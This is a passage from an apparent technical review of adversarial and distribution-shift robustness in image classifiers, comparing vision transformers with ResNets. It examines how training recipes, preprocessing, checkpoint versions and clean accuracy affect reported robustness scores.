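| ResNet-50, none | 76.9 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-50, RandAugment | 77.5 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50, Mixup | 75.9 | 31.5 |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 77.2 | 49.1 |
| ResNet-50, RandAugment and Mixup | 75.7 | 31.7 |
| ResNet-50, RandAugment and CutMix | 76.7 | 52.4 |
| ResNet-50, Mixup and CutMix | 77.1 | 39.8 |
| ResNet-50, all three | 76.4 | 48.6 |
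| DeiT-S, all three | 76.8 | 47.7 |

CutMix alone put ResNet-50 ahead of DeiT-S, probably because it trains the network on images in which a patch from another image hides part of the object. With CutMix and RandAugment, ResNet-50 reached 52.4%, but this slightly overstates its performance because it is the best result from eight recipes compared on the test images. In the like-for-like comparison, where both models use all three augmentations, they are less than a percentage point apart.

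The eight ResNet-50s differ by at most 1.8 points in clean accuracy but by almost 33 points in accuracy under attack. Two models with similar clean accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well their training prepared them for a particular attack.

The result was different under distribution shift. The next table compares DeiT-S with ResNet-50 trained using three of their recipes. The ImageNet-C column gives an error score, so lower is better.

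| Model and recipe | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-C (error) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, full 100-epoch DeiT recipe | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, best combination found | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

The best combination kept SGD, lowered the learning rate smoothly rather than in steps, and added RandAugment and Mixup. It closed only about a third of the gap on ImageNet-A and about half on the other two test sets. Bai and colleagues concluded that training recipes were not the main reason for the transformer's advantage under distribution shift.

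Their search was too narrow to rule out recipes in general. They fixed the learning-rate schedule first, then the optimizer, then the augmentations. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) warns against relying on this kind of step-by-step search. Regularization settings interact, so the best value of one can change when another changes. Methods that add randomness also usually need longer training to help, so a 100-epoch test puts them at a disadvantage.

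Longer training helps ResNet-50 considerably. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, measured 16.7% on ImageNet-A for torchvision's 600-epoch version, well above the 12.2% for DeiT-S with shortened training. But DeiT-S also improves with longer training, reaching 19.2% in a 300-epoch run by Bai and colleagues. The gap gets smaller when both models train for longer, but on this evidence it doesn't disappear.

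### The objection that DeiT was undertrained

Pinto and colleagues object that the shortened recipe makes DeiT "underperform significantly", and the figures support them. Bai and colleagues matched DeiT-S with ResNet-50 entirely by lowering the transformer's accuracy. DeiT-S lost three points of clean accuracy compared with its published 79.8%, while ResNet-50, at 76.9%, did slightly better than the 76.1% of the older torchvision weights.

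Pinto and colleagues argue that results from weakened, retrained models are of limited use to someone choosing the most robust model, because nobody would deploy them. They use unmodified checkpoints instead, which avoids that problem but doesn't separate the effects of training recipe and architecture. Bai and colleagues, who retrained their models, could show that CutMix rather than self-attention accounted for the gap under the Texture Patch Attack.

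The objection still matters when asking what caused a difference in robustness. DeiT-S's small lead under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001 was measured on the version with shortened training. Full training could have raised or lowered its score, and Bai and colleagues report no AutoAttack result for a fully trained DeiT-S.

### Borrowed recipes in adversarial training

A poor choice of training recipe does more harm when the training is adversarial. When Bai and colleagues combined adversarial training with DeiT's usual augmentations, DeiT-S kept only about 4% accuracy under PGD-5. They concluded that images both heavily augmented and attacked were too hard to learn from. Increasing the strength of the augmentations gradually over the first ten epochs raised this accuracy to about 44%.

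They also tried the simpler solution of training DeiT-S the way people train CNNs, with SGD, a stepwise learning rate and no strong augmentation. Training was stable, but the model was much worse.

| Model and recipe | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CNN recipe | 66.8 | 32.3 |
| DeiT-S, CNN recipe | 59.9 | 31.9 |
| DeiT-S, adapted DeiT recipe | 66.5 | 40.3 |

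The two models look equally robust when both are trained with the CNN recipe, but the transformer leads by eight points with a recipe that suits DeiT-S. The low clean accuracy of 59.9% in the first comparison is a sign that something went wrong, even though training both models the same way might seem fairer.

Bai and colleagues suggest two causes: transformers easily overfit without strong augmentation, and the gradients in their attention layers vary greatly in size, which AdamW can compensate for but SGD can't. They changed the augmentation and the optimizer together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

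Applying the transformer's training settings to ResNet-50 also caused problems. Adversarial training collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with strong augmentation. The transformer's GELU activation function did transfer, and it brought ResNet-50 level with DeiT-S.

Bai and colleagues cite Shao and colleagues as an example of adversarially training a transformer with a CNN's recipe. The ViT did no better than a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, possibly in part because the recipe didn't suit it.

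### One checkpoint, two scores

Even with fixed weights, a model's accuracy depends on how the tester prepares the images. The standard procedure for ImageNet is to resize each image to 256 pixels, cut out the central 224 × 224 pixels and rescale the colour values, but the timm library recommends settings for each model. A network may be less accurate on images whose size or colour scale differs from that of its training images.

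Pinto and colleagues reported results with the standard procedure in their main paper and with timm's settings in the supplement. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard procedure first.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 74.03 → 80.05 | 10.97 → 26.89 | 39.87 → 38.98 |
| BiT-R152x4 | 78.16 → 84.49 | 30.84 → 58.52 | 47.57 → 54.06 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 86.58 → 86.58 | 61.11 → 61.11 | 66.01 → 66.01 |
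| ViT-L/16 | 84.38 → 84.33 | 47.08 → 46.36 | 61.54 → 61.75 |
| Swin-L | 85.83 → 85.95 | 59.52 → 58.96 | 64.24 → 64.44 |

The change barely affects ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin, but it transforms BiT. With standard preprocessing, BiT-R152x4 trails ViT-L/16 by 16 points on ImageNet-A. With timm's settings, it leads by 12. (The supplement's text says that BiT-R50x1 rises to 38.98% on ImageNet-A, but Pinto and colleagues' own table lists that figure under ImageNet-R and gives 26.89% for ImageNet-A.)

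They defend the common procedure because it treats all models alike and because tuning preprocessing for each model could overfit the test set. Overfitting is a legitimate concern. PyTorch describes choosing a new resize value for ResNet-50 by trying several on half of the ImageNet validation set and confirming the choice on the other half. But that adjustment gained only 0.2 points, far less than the six points at stake for BiT.

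The BiT score of 84.49% is closer to the truth than 78.16%. Kolesnikov and colleagues reported 85.39% for their largest BiT network after pre-training on ImageNet-21k, about seven points above the lower score. So although Pinto and colleagues had criticized others for weakening one side of a comparison, their main results understate how well the older CNNs perform. This does not affect their conclusions about ConvNeXt and the transformers.

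In the study by Shao and colleagues, ViT-B/16 fell short by the same amount, about six points. Preprocessing alone can have an effect that large, but the match doesn't prove that it caused the shortfall.

The corrupted images in ImageNet-C come already resized and cropped, but Gavrikov and Keuper note that some earlier studies resized and cropped them again. This removes detail and makes the scores hard to compare with those on clean images. They also found that some researchers had used inconsistent preprocessing, and that researchers commonly copy results from other papers. To avoid both problems, they tested all their models on the same system with the same image preparation.

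### Several official checkpoints of one architecture

Fu and colleagues ask for "official and latest" models, but an official checkpoint is not always the latest. Torchvision has two official sets of weights for ResNet-50. V1 was trained with a 90-epoch recipe and has a clean accuracy of 76.13%. V2 has the same architecture and reaches 80.86%, but it was released in late 2021, too late for the studies that Fu and colleagues criticized.

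V2 was trained for 600 epochs with a smoother learning-rate schedule, stronger augmentation (including Mixup and CutMix) and averaging of the weights from different points in training. PyTorch lists the gain from each change and credits longer training with the largest, 1.8 points, but cautions that it would have helped much less without the changes made before it. Most of the figures are the best of three runs rather than the average.

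Gavrikov and Keuper tested 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in training. The table shows five of them, none trained adversarially. Here the ImageNet-C column gives accuracy, so higher is better. The model in the first row was trained with the original recipe, and its clean accuracy is almost identical to V1's.

| ResNet-50 version | Epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | Accuracy under PGD-40 (%) |
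|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 90 | 76.15 | 0.03 | 41.12 | 18.39 |
| timm A3 | 100 | 77.55 | 6.35 | 41.03 | 23.32 |
| timm A2 | 300 | 79.80 | 7.36 | 48.98 | 27.03 |
| timm A1 | 600 | 80.10 | 11.03 | 50.93 | 27.74 |
| torchvision V2 | 600 | 80.34 | 16.73 | 50.02 | 39.90 |

The newer torchvision weights have more than twice the robust accuracy of those trained with the original recipe. Random variation between training runs can hardly explain that gap. Another ResNet-50 in the study, trained without attacks by a different group, had 75.81% clean accuracy and 18.88% accuracy under PGD, only half a point from the first row.

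Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of these differences. A variant of A1 called A1H has the same clean accuracy as A1, 80.10%, but its accuracy under PGD is 36.11%, over eight points higher. Among the versions without adversarial training, robust accuracy ranges from 12.33% for a network trained only on stylized images to 50.70% for one trained with NoisyMix, an augmentation method. Many gaps that researchers have attributed to architecture are smaller than this range.

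The PGD attack is a weak point of the study. It allows changes of up to 0.5/255 but takes steps of 2/255, four times as large. Every step therefore ends at the edge of the permitted range, so the attack tries only the two extreme changes to nearly every colour value. All the robust accuracies are upper bounds, and since the recipes use different losses and some soften the labels, PGD may overestimate the robustness of some models more than others. Gavrikov and Keuper did not run AutoAttack, which would be the obvious check and could shrink the 21-point gap between V2 and the original recipe.

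*RoBIC* (2021), an earlier benchmark of classifier robustness, found a similar result with different attacks. It scores models by how much distortion an attack needs, so higher is better. On 1,000 ImageNet images, torchvision's ResNet-50 at the time scored 0.10 against white-box attacks and 2.77 against black-box attacks, while the timm version scored 0.15 and 4.35. The timm version also had higher clean accuracy, 80.5% compared with 77.9%.

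A paper that says only that it used "the official ResNet-50" therefore doesn't specify which weights. Torchvision adds to the ambiguity by letting users load the default weights without naming a version. PyTorch lists V2 as the current default for ResNet-50, but its documentation warns that the default may change between releases, so the same line of code could load a different model a year later.

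### How the choice of weights changes the cost of robustness

The version of the weights also affects estimates of how much clean accuracy adversarial training costs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ("vanilla") models. The measure is a simple difference:

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}}=\text{clean accuracy of the robust model}-\text{clean accuracy of the reference model}$$

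The gap depends heavily on which ordinary model is used as the reference. The 30 ImageNet models average 17.9 points below the best ordinary model of any kind, but 8.5 points below ordinary models with the same or a closely related architecture. For these matched references, Bunzel deliberately used torchvision's V1 weights rather than V2.

V2 would make the cost look considerably higher. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, lists clean accuracies for two adversarially trained ResNet-50s.

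| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy (%) | Difference from V1 (76.13%) | Difference from V2 (80.86%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues | 64.02 | −12.1 | −16.8 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 62.56 | −13.6 | −18.3 |

For the first model, the apparent loss of accuracy rises by almost 40% even though the robust model is unchanged. The overall average is less affected, because each ResNet-50 among the 30 models would shift it by only 0.16 points. Most of the reference models are newer and more accurate, with a median clean accuracy of 83.1%.

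V1 is the better reference for the effect of adversarial training itself, at least for these older models. Gavrikov and Keuper's collection includes a series of ResNet-50s trained against changes of different maximum sizes. The one trained against changes of up to 4/255 has a clean accuracy of 63.87%, and the one trained with a maximum of zero has 75.81%. The difference of 11.9 points is close to the 12.1 points between the robust model and V1. The gap between the robust model and V2 is larger because it also includes the benefit V2 gets from 510 more epochs and stronger augmentation. For someone deciding what to deploy, however, V2 is the relevant alternative, and the robust model is 16.8 points less accurate.

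Bunzel says that matching architectures isolates the effect of adversarial training, but this holds only if the training recipes otherwise match. One robust ImageNet model scores 0.39 points higher than its ordinary counterpart, which may mean that the counterpart had a weaker recipe. Bunzel acknowledges that the reference accuracies come from sources with different preprocessing and recipes, and proposes testing all the models under one protocol in future.

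### What to report about a checkpoint

Most of these problems would be easy to spot if papers gave a few more details about their models:

- The exact name and source of the weights, with the library version. For torchvision's ResNet-50, that means stating V1 or V2.
- The image size, cropping and colour scaling used for each model, and whether they match the settings its developers recommend.
- The clean accuracy measured in the study, next to the published figure. A shortfall of several points, as with BiT-R152x4, should prompt a search for the cause before anyone runs an attack.
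- The pre-training data and the full recipe, including the augmentations. CutMix matters especially if the study uses patches.
- For retrained models, how much tuning each architecture received, how many training runs there were, and how the official checkpoint does under the same attack.

If the compute is available, the best test is to train two architectures with two recipes each, one tuned for each architecture, as Wightman and colleagues did for clean accuracy. Running the attack on all four models would show whether the ranking stays the same when the recipe changes. If it doesn't, the difference is between combinations of architecture and training, and researchers can't attribute it to self-attention or convolution alone.

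## How lower clean accuracy enters the robustness score

Fu and colleagues' third complaint was that some models in the 2021 comparisons had lower clean accuracy than the official versions. Lower clean accuracy reduces a model's robust accuracy even if the model resists attacks as well as the official version does.

### Robust accuracy as a product

Suppose a model classifies C of N test images correctly before an attack and K correctly afterwards. An image that it misclassified from the start counts as lost, because the attacker can leave it unchanged. All K surviving images are therefore among the original C, and

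$$R=\frac{K}{N}=\frac{C}{N}\cdot\frac{K}{C}=A\cdot S$$

where R is robust accuracy, A is clean accuracy and S is the survival rate. A model with 80% clean accuracy that keeps half of its correct answers has a robust accuracy of 40%.

If the survival rate stays the same, robust accuracy falls in proportion to clean accuracy. The ViT-B/16 that Shao and colleagues tested had 75.7% clean accuracy and 39.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its survival rate was 52.6%. Benz and colleagues measured 81.4% clean accuracy for a model of the same name. The extra 5.7 points would have added about 3.0 points of robust accuracy at the same survival rate, but none under an attack that no image survives.

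Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write the same relation as a sum:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of images the model gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share of images that the model gets right without an attack but that are close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. In the notation above, boundary error is A − R, or A(1 − S).

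### Scores that rank the same models differently

Researchers report the damage from an attack in at least three ways: robust accuracy, attack success rate (1 − S) and the absolute drop in accuracy (A − R). The table applies all three to two invented models, P with 80% clean accuracy and Q with 60%.

| Budget and score | P | Q | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small budget: robust accuracy | 44% | 30% | P |
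| Small budget: attack success rate | 45% | 50% | P |
| Small budget: absolute drop | 36 points | 30 points | Q |
| Large budget: robust accuracy | 24% | 21% | P |
| Large budget: attack success rate | 70% | 65% | Q |
| Large budget: absolute drop | 56 points | 39 points | Q |

Of the three scores, the absolute drop favours inaccurate models most, because they have less accuracy to lose. If an attack reduces two models to zero accuracy, each one's drop equals its clean accuracy, so the model with lower clean accuracy gets the better score. The three scores are guaranteed to rank two models the same way only when the more accurate model also has the smaller drop.

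A published "attack success rate" may also count the model's ordinary mistakes, as Shao and colleagues' figures apparently do.

### Splitting a real gap

When two models differ in both clean accuracy and survival rate, the identity splits the gap in their robust accuracy into a part due to each. Bai and colleagues adversarially trained DeiT-S twice, once with a CNN's recipe, which suited it badly, and once with a recipe adapted for it.

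| DeiT-S | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-100 | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN recipe | 59.9% | 31.9% | 53.3% |
| Adapted DeiT recipe | 66.5% | 40.32% | 60.6% |
| Difference | 6.6 points | 8.42 points | 7.4 points |

One way to split the 8.42 points is to change clean accuracy first, at the old survival rate, and then the survival rate:

$$R_2-R_1=(A_2-A_1)\,S_1+A_2\,(S_2-S_1)$$

The first term is 6.6 × 0.533 = 3.5 points and the second is 66.5 × 0.074 = 4.9 points. Changing the survival rate first gives

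$$R_2-R_1=(A_2-A_1)\,S_2+A_1\,(S_2-S_1)$$

which is 6.6 × 0.606 = 4.0 points for clean accuracy and 59.9 × 0.074 = 4.4 for survival. Neither order is more correct than the other. Lower clean accuracy therefore accounts for 3.5 to 4.0 points of the loss, or 42% to 48% of it, and the lower survival rate accounts for the rest.

This better DeiT-S leads the adversarially trained ResNet-50 with ReLU by almost as much, 8.1 points, but this lead comes entirely from its higher survival rate (60.6% against 48.3%). Its clean accuracy is lower (66.5% against 66.8%), which reduces the lead slightly.

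Models with similar robustness scores can also differ in clean accuracy and in the share of correct answers that survive an attack. With the CNN recipe, DeiT-S and the ReLU ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy under PGD-100 (31.9% and 32.3%), but 53.3% of DeiT-S's correct answers survived the attack, compared with 48.3% of ResNet-50's. Relative to ResNet-50, DeiT-S's higher survival rate raised its score by 3.0 to 3.3 points, and its lower clean accuracy lowered it by 3.3 to 3.7.

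This calculation doesn't identify causes. It assumes that the extra images a model classifies correctly when trained with a better recipe would withstand attack at the average rate. Many of them probably lie near a decision boundary and are easy to attack, in which case they contribute less than 3.5 points. A researcher with image-by-image results could settle this by counting the images that the better model classifies correctly under attack but the weaker model misclassified before the attack.

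### Clean errors in corruption scores

Scores for distribution shift have the same problem. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C along with two ways to score it. For corruption type c, they add up a model's error rates E over the five levels of severity s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a CNN from 2012:

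$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 types, in per cent, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. The relative version subtracts each model's clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

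The two scores can point in opposite directions.

| Model | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE improved by 23 points while relative mCE got slightly worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness itself had barely changed and that most of the apparent progress came from higher clean accuracy. DenseNet-121 is an exception. It scores better than ResNet-50 on both measures despite making more clean errors, so clean accuracy can't explain its advantage.

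Their conclusion about ResNet-50 depends on measuring the absolute drop in accuracy rather than the share of clean accuracy retained. Averaged over all corruptions, AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% to about 21%, a drop of 35 points, and ResNet-50's falls from 76.1% to about 39%, a drop of 37. ResNet-50 is slightly worse by that measure, but it keeps 51% of its clean accuracy, compared with 37% for AlexNet, which looks like considerable progress. Relative mCE, like the absolute drop under attack, favors models with low clean accuracy.

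Scores called mCE aren't always comparable between papers, either. Bai and colleagues report an mCE of 57.9 for their standard ResNet-50, far below the 76.7 in the table. They probably left out the division by AlexNet's errors, because 57.9 is much closer to the roughly 61% average error that Hendrycks and Dietterich's figures imply for their own ResNet-50.

### Effective robustness

Instead of subtracting or dividing, a researcher can ask what shifted accuracy to expect from a model with a given clean accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models and fitted a trend to those with no special robustness training. A model's effective robustness is its distance above or below that trend:

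$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the trend's prediction of acc₂ from acc₁. The trend is a straight line after a logit transformation, ln(x/(1 − x)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

Taori and colleagues illustrate the need for a baseline with two hypothetical models. Under a distribution shift, the first model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and the second's from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the shifted images, but they would call the first more robust.

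A high effective robustness (ρ) doesn't make a model useful, so it is paired with relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a robustness method brings to a given model. The two measures can conflict. On a test of consistency across neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so the ordinary versions were, on average, more accurate on the shifted images too.

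The method depends on the trend being tight. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) found that it often is. For 219 models, ImageNet accuracy explained 99.6% of the variance in ImageNet-V2 accuracy after a transformation similar to the logit. On CIFAR-10, changing model size, regularization, the amount of training data or training length moved models along the line but not off it. On shifts like these, a shortened training recipe should therefore lower a model's shifted accuracy but have little effect on its effective robustness.

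The linear trend between clean accuracy and accuracy on shifted data doesn't hold everywhere. Models that scored 95% on tissue images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. When Gaussian noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, clean accuracy explained only 44% of the variance in accuracy on the noisy images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the trend, so that models with higher standard accuracy do worse on shifted data.

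Adversarial attacks are another exception. Miller and colleagues prove a near-linear relation between clean and shifted accuracy for a simple model of the data, but only if the direction of the shift is independent of the classifiers being tested. An attacker chooses the direction based on the classifier, so the proof doesn't apply. Effective robustness therefore can't correct a comparison under PGD or AutoAttack for differences in clean accuracy.

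The baseline also becomes ambiguous when the models had different training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. On ImageNet-V2, the YFCC models seemed more robust when the baseline was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when it was accuracy on held-out YFCC images. A model tends to score poorly on a standard test set that doesn't match its training data, so the trend predicts a low accuracy on the shifted test set, which the model easily exceeds.

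Shi and colleagues correct for this by predicting shifted accuracy from both standard test sets at once. With this correction, the average effective robustness of the YFCC models fell from 2.6 points to 0.8, and that of models trained on LAION, another captioned collection, fell from 6.0 points to zero. The correction requires knowing what each model was trained on, so it can't be used on models with private training data. A comparison between a transformer pre-trained on a large outside dataset and a CNN trained only on ImageNet could have the same problem.

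### Matching models on clean accuracy

A simpler approach is to compare models with the same clean accuracy. Bai and colleagues did this by shortening DeiT-S's training, which drew the objection that they had weakened the model. They also trained DeiTs and ResNets for 300 epochs with DeiT's full recipe and matched their clean accuracy by choosing larger ResNets.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (error) |
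|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.1 | 8.8 | 9.5 | 50.3 |
| DeiT-S | 79.9 | 19.2 | 15.1 | 42.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 80.2 | 17.6 | 11.9 | 45.8 |
| DeiT-B | 81.8 | 27.9 | 17.9 | 38.0 |
| ResNet-200 | 82.1 | 23.8 | 13.6 | 40.8 |

DeiT-S leads ResNet-50 by 10.4 points on ImageNet-A, but Bai and colleagues call that comparison unfair because DeiT-S is also 1.8 points more accurate on clean images. Against ResNet-101, which is 0.3 points more accurate than DeiT-S on clean images, the lead is only 1.6 points. Switching from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 shrinks the lead less on the other tests, from 7.5 to 3.0 points on ImageNet-C and from 5.6 to 3.2 on Stylized-ImageNet. DeiT-B leads ResNet-200 on all three tests.

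ImageNet-A probably exaggerates the effect of clean accuracy because it consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while above that level each extra percentage point of ImageNet accuracy comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Some of ResNet-101's advantage over ResNet-50 may therefore come from how the test set was built. The other two tests are a better guide, and on those DeiT-S keeps about half of its lead when compared with a matched ResNet.

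This match gives the CNN about twice the capacity, since ResNet-101 has about 45 million parameters and DeiT-S has about 22 million. Someone looking for the most robust model of a given size should instead compare DeiT-S with ResNet-50 and accept the difference in clean accuracy as part of the result. The comparison with ResNet-101 is suited to testing whether DeiT-S is more robust than its accuracy predicts.

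### Why clean accuracy cannot be adjusted away

Comparing survival rates without clean accuracy can favor a classifier that ignores its input, as an example from Zhang and colleagues shows. They divide a line into strips of width ε and alternate the correct label from strip to strip. A perfect classifier makes no clean errors, but every point lies within ε of a boundary, so an attacker can always succeed, and both its survival rate and its robust accuracy are zero. A classifier that gives every point the same label is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its survival rate is 100% and its robust accuracy is 50%.

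Real training involves a milder form of this trade-off. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that in a fairly simple setting, a model can't become robust to attack without losing standard accuracy. Zhang and colleagues built a training method with a setting that controls how much weight accuracy and robustness each get. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) had also found evidence of the trade-off in ordinary training. Among the 18 ImageNet models it studied, the more accurate networks tended to need smaller adversarial changes to fool them. But higher clean accuracy doesn't always reduce robustness. Newer training recipes for ResNet-50 raised both its clean accuracy and its accuracy under PGD.

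Correcting for clean accuracy can produce a score that no real model has achieved. The ReLU ResNet-50 that Bai and colleagues trained adversarially had 66.8% clean accuracy and 26.4% under AutoAttack at 4/255, so 39.6% of its correct predictions survived the attack. Applying that survival rate to the ordinary ResNet-50's 76.9% clean accuracy would give a robust accuracy of 30.4%. But the ordinary ResNet-50's survival rate at that budget was zero, and the adversarially trained model lost about ten points of clean accuracy in exchange for its higher rate. DeiT-S trained with the CNN recipe is different, because a more suitable recipe improved both its clean accuracy and its survival rate. Low clean accuracy alone doesn't show whether the cause was a tradeoff for robustness or poor training.

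Bunzel reports the loss of clean accuracy and robust accuracy separately, because combining them into any single score would hide information.

Survival rates also cover different images for each model. Suppose two hypothetical models, P and Q, are tested on 100 images with the large budget. Before the attack, P classifies 80 correctly, including all 60 that Q does. Under attack, Q still classifies 21 of its 60 correctly, or 35%. P still classifies 22 of those 60 and 2 of its other 20 correctly, for a total of 24 out of 80, or 30%. P is more robust on the shared images, but its survival rate is lower because it also includes 20 harder images that Q misclassified before the attack.

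Testing only on shared images, as Aldahdooh and colleagues did, removes this problem. However, the set of images then depends on which models are compared, and adding one weak model would remove many of the harder images for the others. A study can avoid relying on that choice by reporting each model's clean and robust accuracy on the full test set as well as its survival rate on the shared images.

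## The comparison repeated with stronger attacks, newer transformers and official weights

After listing the three faults, Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison in the same appendix. They attacked 13 ImageNet models with official weights: three sizes of DeiT, three of Swin, two of LeViT, four ResNets and VGG-16. Transformers were again more robust, but the margin depended heavily on the transformer and the attack.

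### Models, attacks and scores

They ran PGD-20 at budgets of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005, and AutoAttack with its default settings at 0.001 and 0.003. The other two attacks are versions of one that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017. CW-L2 looks for a small change that makes some wrong class outscore the correct one, by minimizing

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i,\ 0\Big)$$

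The first term keeps the change small. The second stays positive until a wrong class scores highest, and the constant c sets the balance between them. CW-L∞ instead limits the change to each colour value, as PGD does. The limit here is 0.003 or 0.005.

The table gives clean accuracy and most of the robust accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Clean | PGD-20, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.001 | PGD-20, 0.003 | AutoAttack, 0.003 | CW-L2 | CW-L∞, 0.003 |
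|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 71.78 | 22.60 | 22.29 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 9.95 | 9.10 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.15 | 35.00 | 25.42 | 1.42 | 1.23 | 10.80 | 13.39 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.25 | 37.20 | 27.92 | 2.10 | 1.88 | 11.19 | 15.36 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.31 | 42.09 | 39.58 | 2.56 | 2.34 | 15.20 | 17.24 |
| VGG-16 | 71.30 | 23.24 | 15.42 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 8.15 | 7.84 |
| DeiT-Ti | 72.02 | 41.51 | 38.29 | 6.73 | 5.75 | 30.08 | 28.74 |
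| DeiT-S | 79.53 | 53.70 | 51.88 | 11.40 | 7.70 | 43.78 | 44.22 |
| DeiT-B | 81.90 | 52.20 | 51.08 | 10.10 | 8.62 | 43.77 | 47.40 |
| Swin-T | 80.96 | 38.80 | 35.81 | 2.72 | 2.04 | 28.84 | 35.10 |
| Swin-S | 82.37 | 47.20 | 43.25 | 6.79 | 4.58 | 30.32 | 41.22 |
| Swin-B | 84.48 | 47.16 | 44.58 | 7.30 | 6.52 | 34.34 | 43.57 |
| LeViT-256 | 81.60 | 36.42 | 31.25 | 3.00 | 2.29 | 43.94 | 46.57 |
| LeViT-384 | 82.60 | 42.19 | 35.83 | 3.08 | 2.50 | 47.15 | 50.22 |

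The clean accuracies suggest that this benchmark avoided the third fault, the use of unofficial checkpoints. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 are within 0.02 points of the figures in PyTorch's documentation, while ResNet-101 and ResNet-18 are 0.9 and 2.0 points above theirs. VGG-16 and DeiT-S are only about 0.3 points below their published figures.

Fu and colleagues used 2,500 test images in their main experiments. The benchmark may have used a different number, since 53.70% of 2,500 is 1,342.5, which is not a whole number.

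### The lead that survived

DeiT-S and ResNet-50 are similar in size, with about 22 and 25.6 million parameters. At ε = 0.001, DeiT-S led by 18.7 points under PGD-20 and by 26.5 under AutoAttack. The gap widened because the stronger attack took another 9.6 points from ResNet-50 but only 1.8 from DeiT-S. Testing with PGD-20 alone would have understated the transformer's lead here.

At 0.003, the stronger attack instead reduced the lead from 10.0 points to 6.5, because ResNet-50's accuracy was already near zero and could hardly fall further.

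Nearly all of DeiT-S's lead comes from the larger share of its correct answers that survive the attacks. Its clean accuracy is 3.4 points higher, but by the survival-rate method this accounts for about 1.6 to 2.3 points of the 18.7-point lead under PGD-20 and 1.1 to 2.2 points of the 26.5-point lead under AutoAttack.

The size of the lead is much less certain than its direction. With the same attack and budget, Bai and colleagues measured 22.1% for DeiT-S and 17.8% for ResNet-50, a lead of only 4.3 points. Their shortened training recipe for DeiT-S could explain much of the difference between 22.1% and 51.88%, but their ResNet-50 also scored 7.6 points lower than the official one, even though the two ResNet-50s had simple training recipes of similar length and clean accuracies within a point of each other. Some other difference, in the training or in how the two groups ran AutoAttack, must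 also matter.

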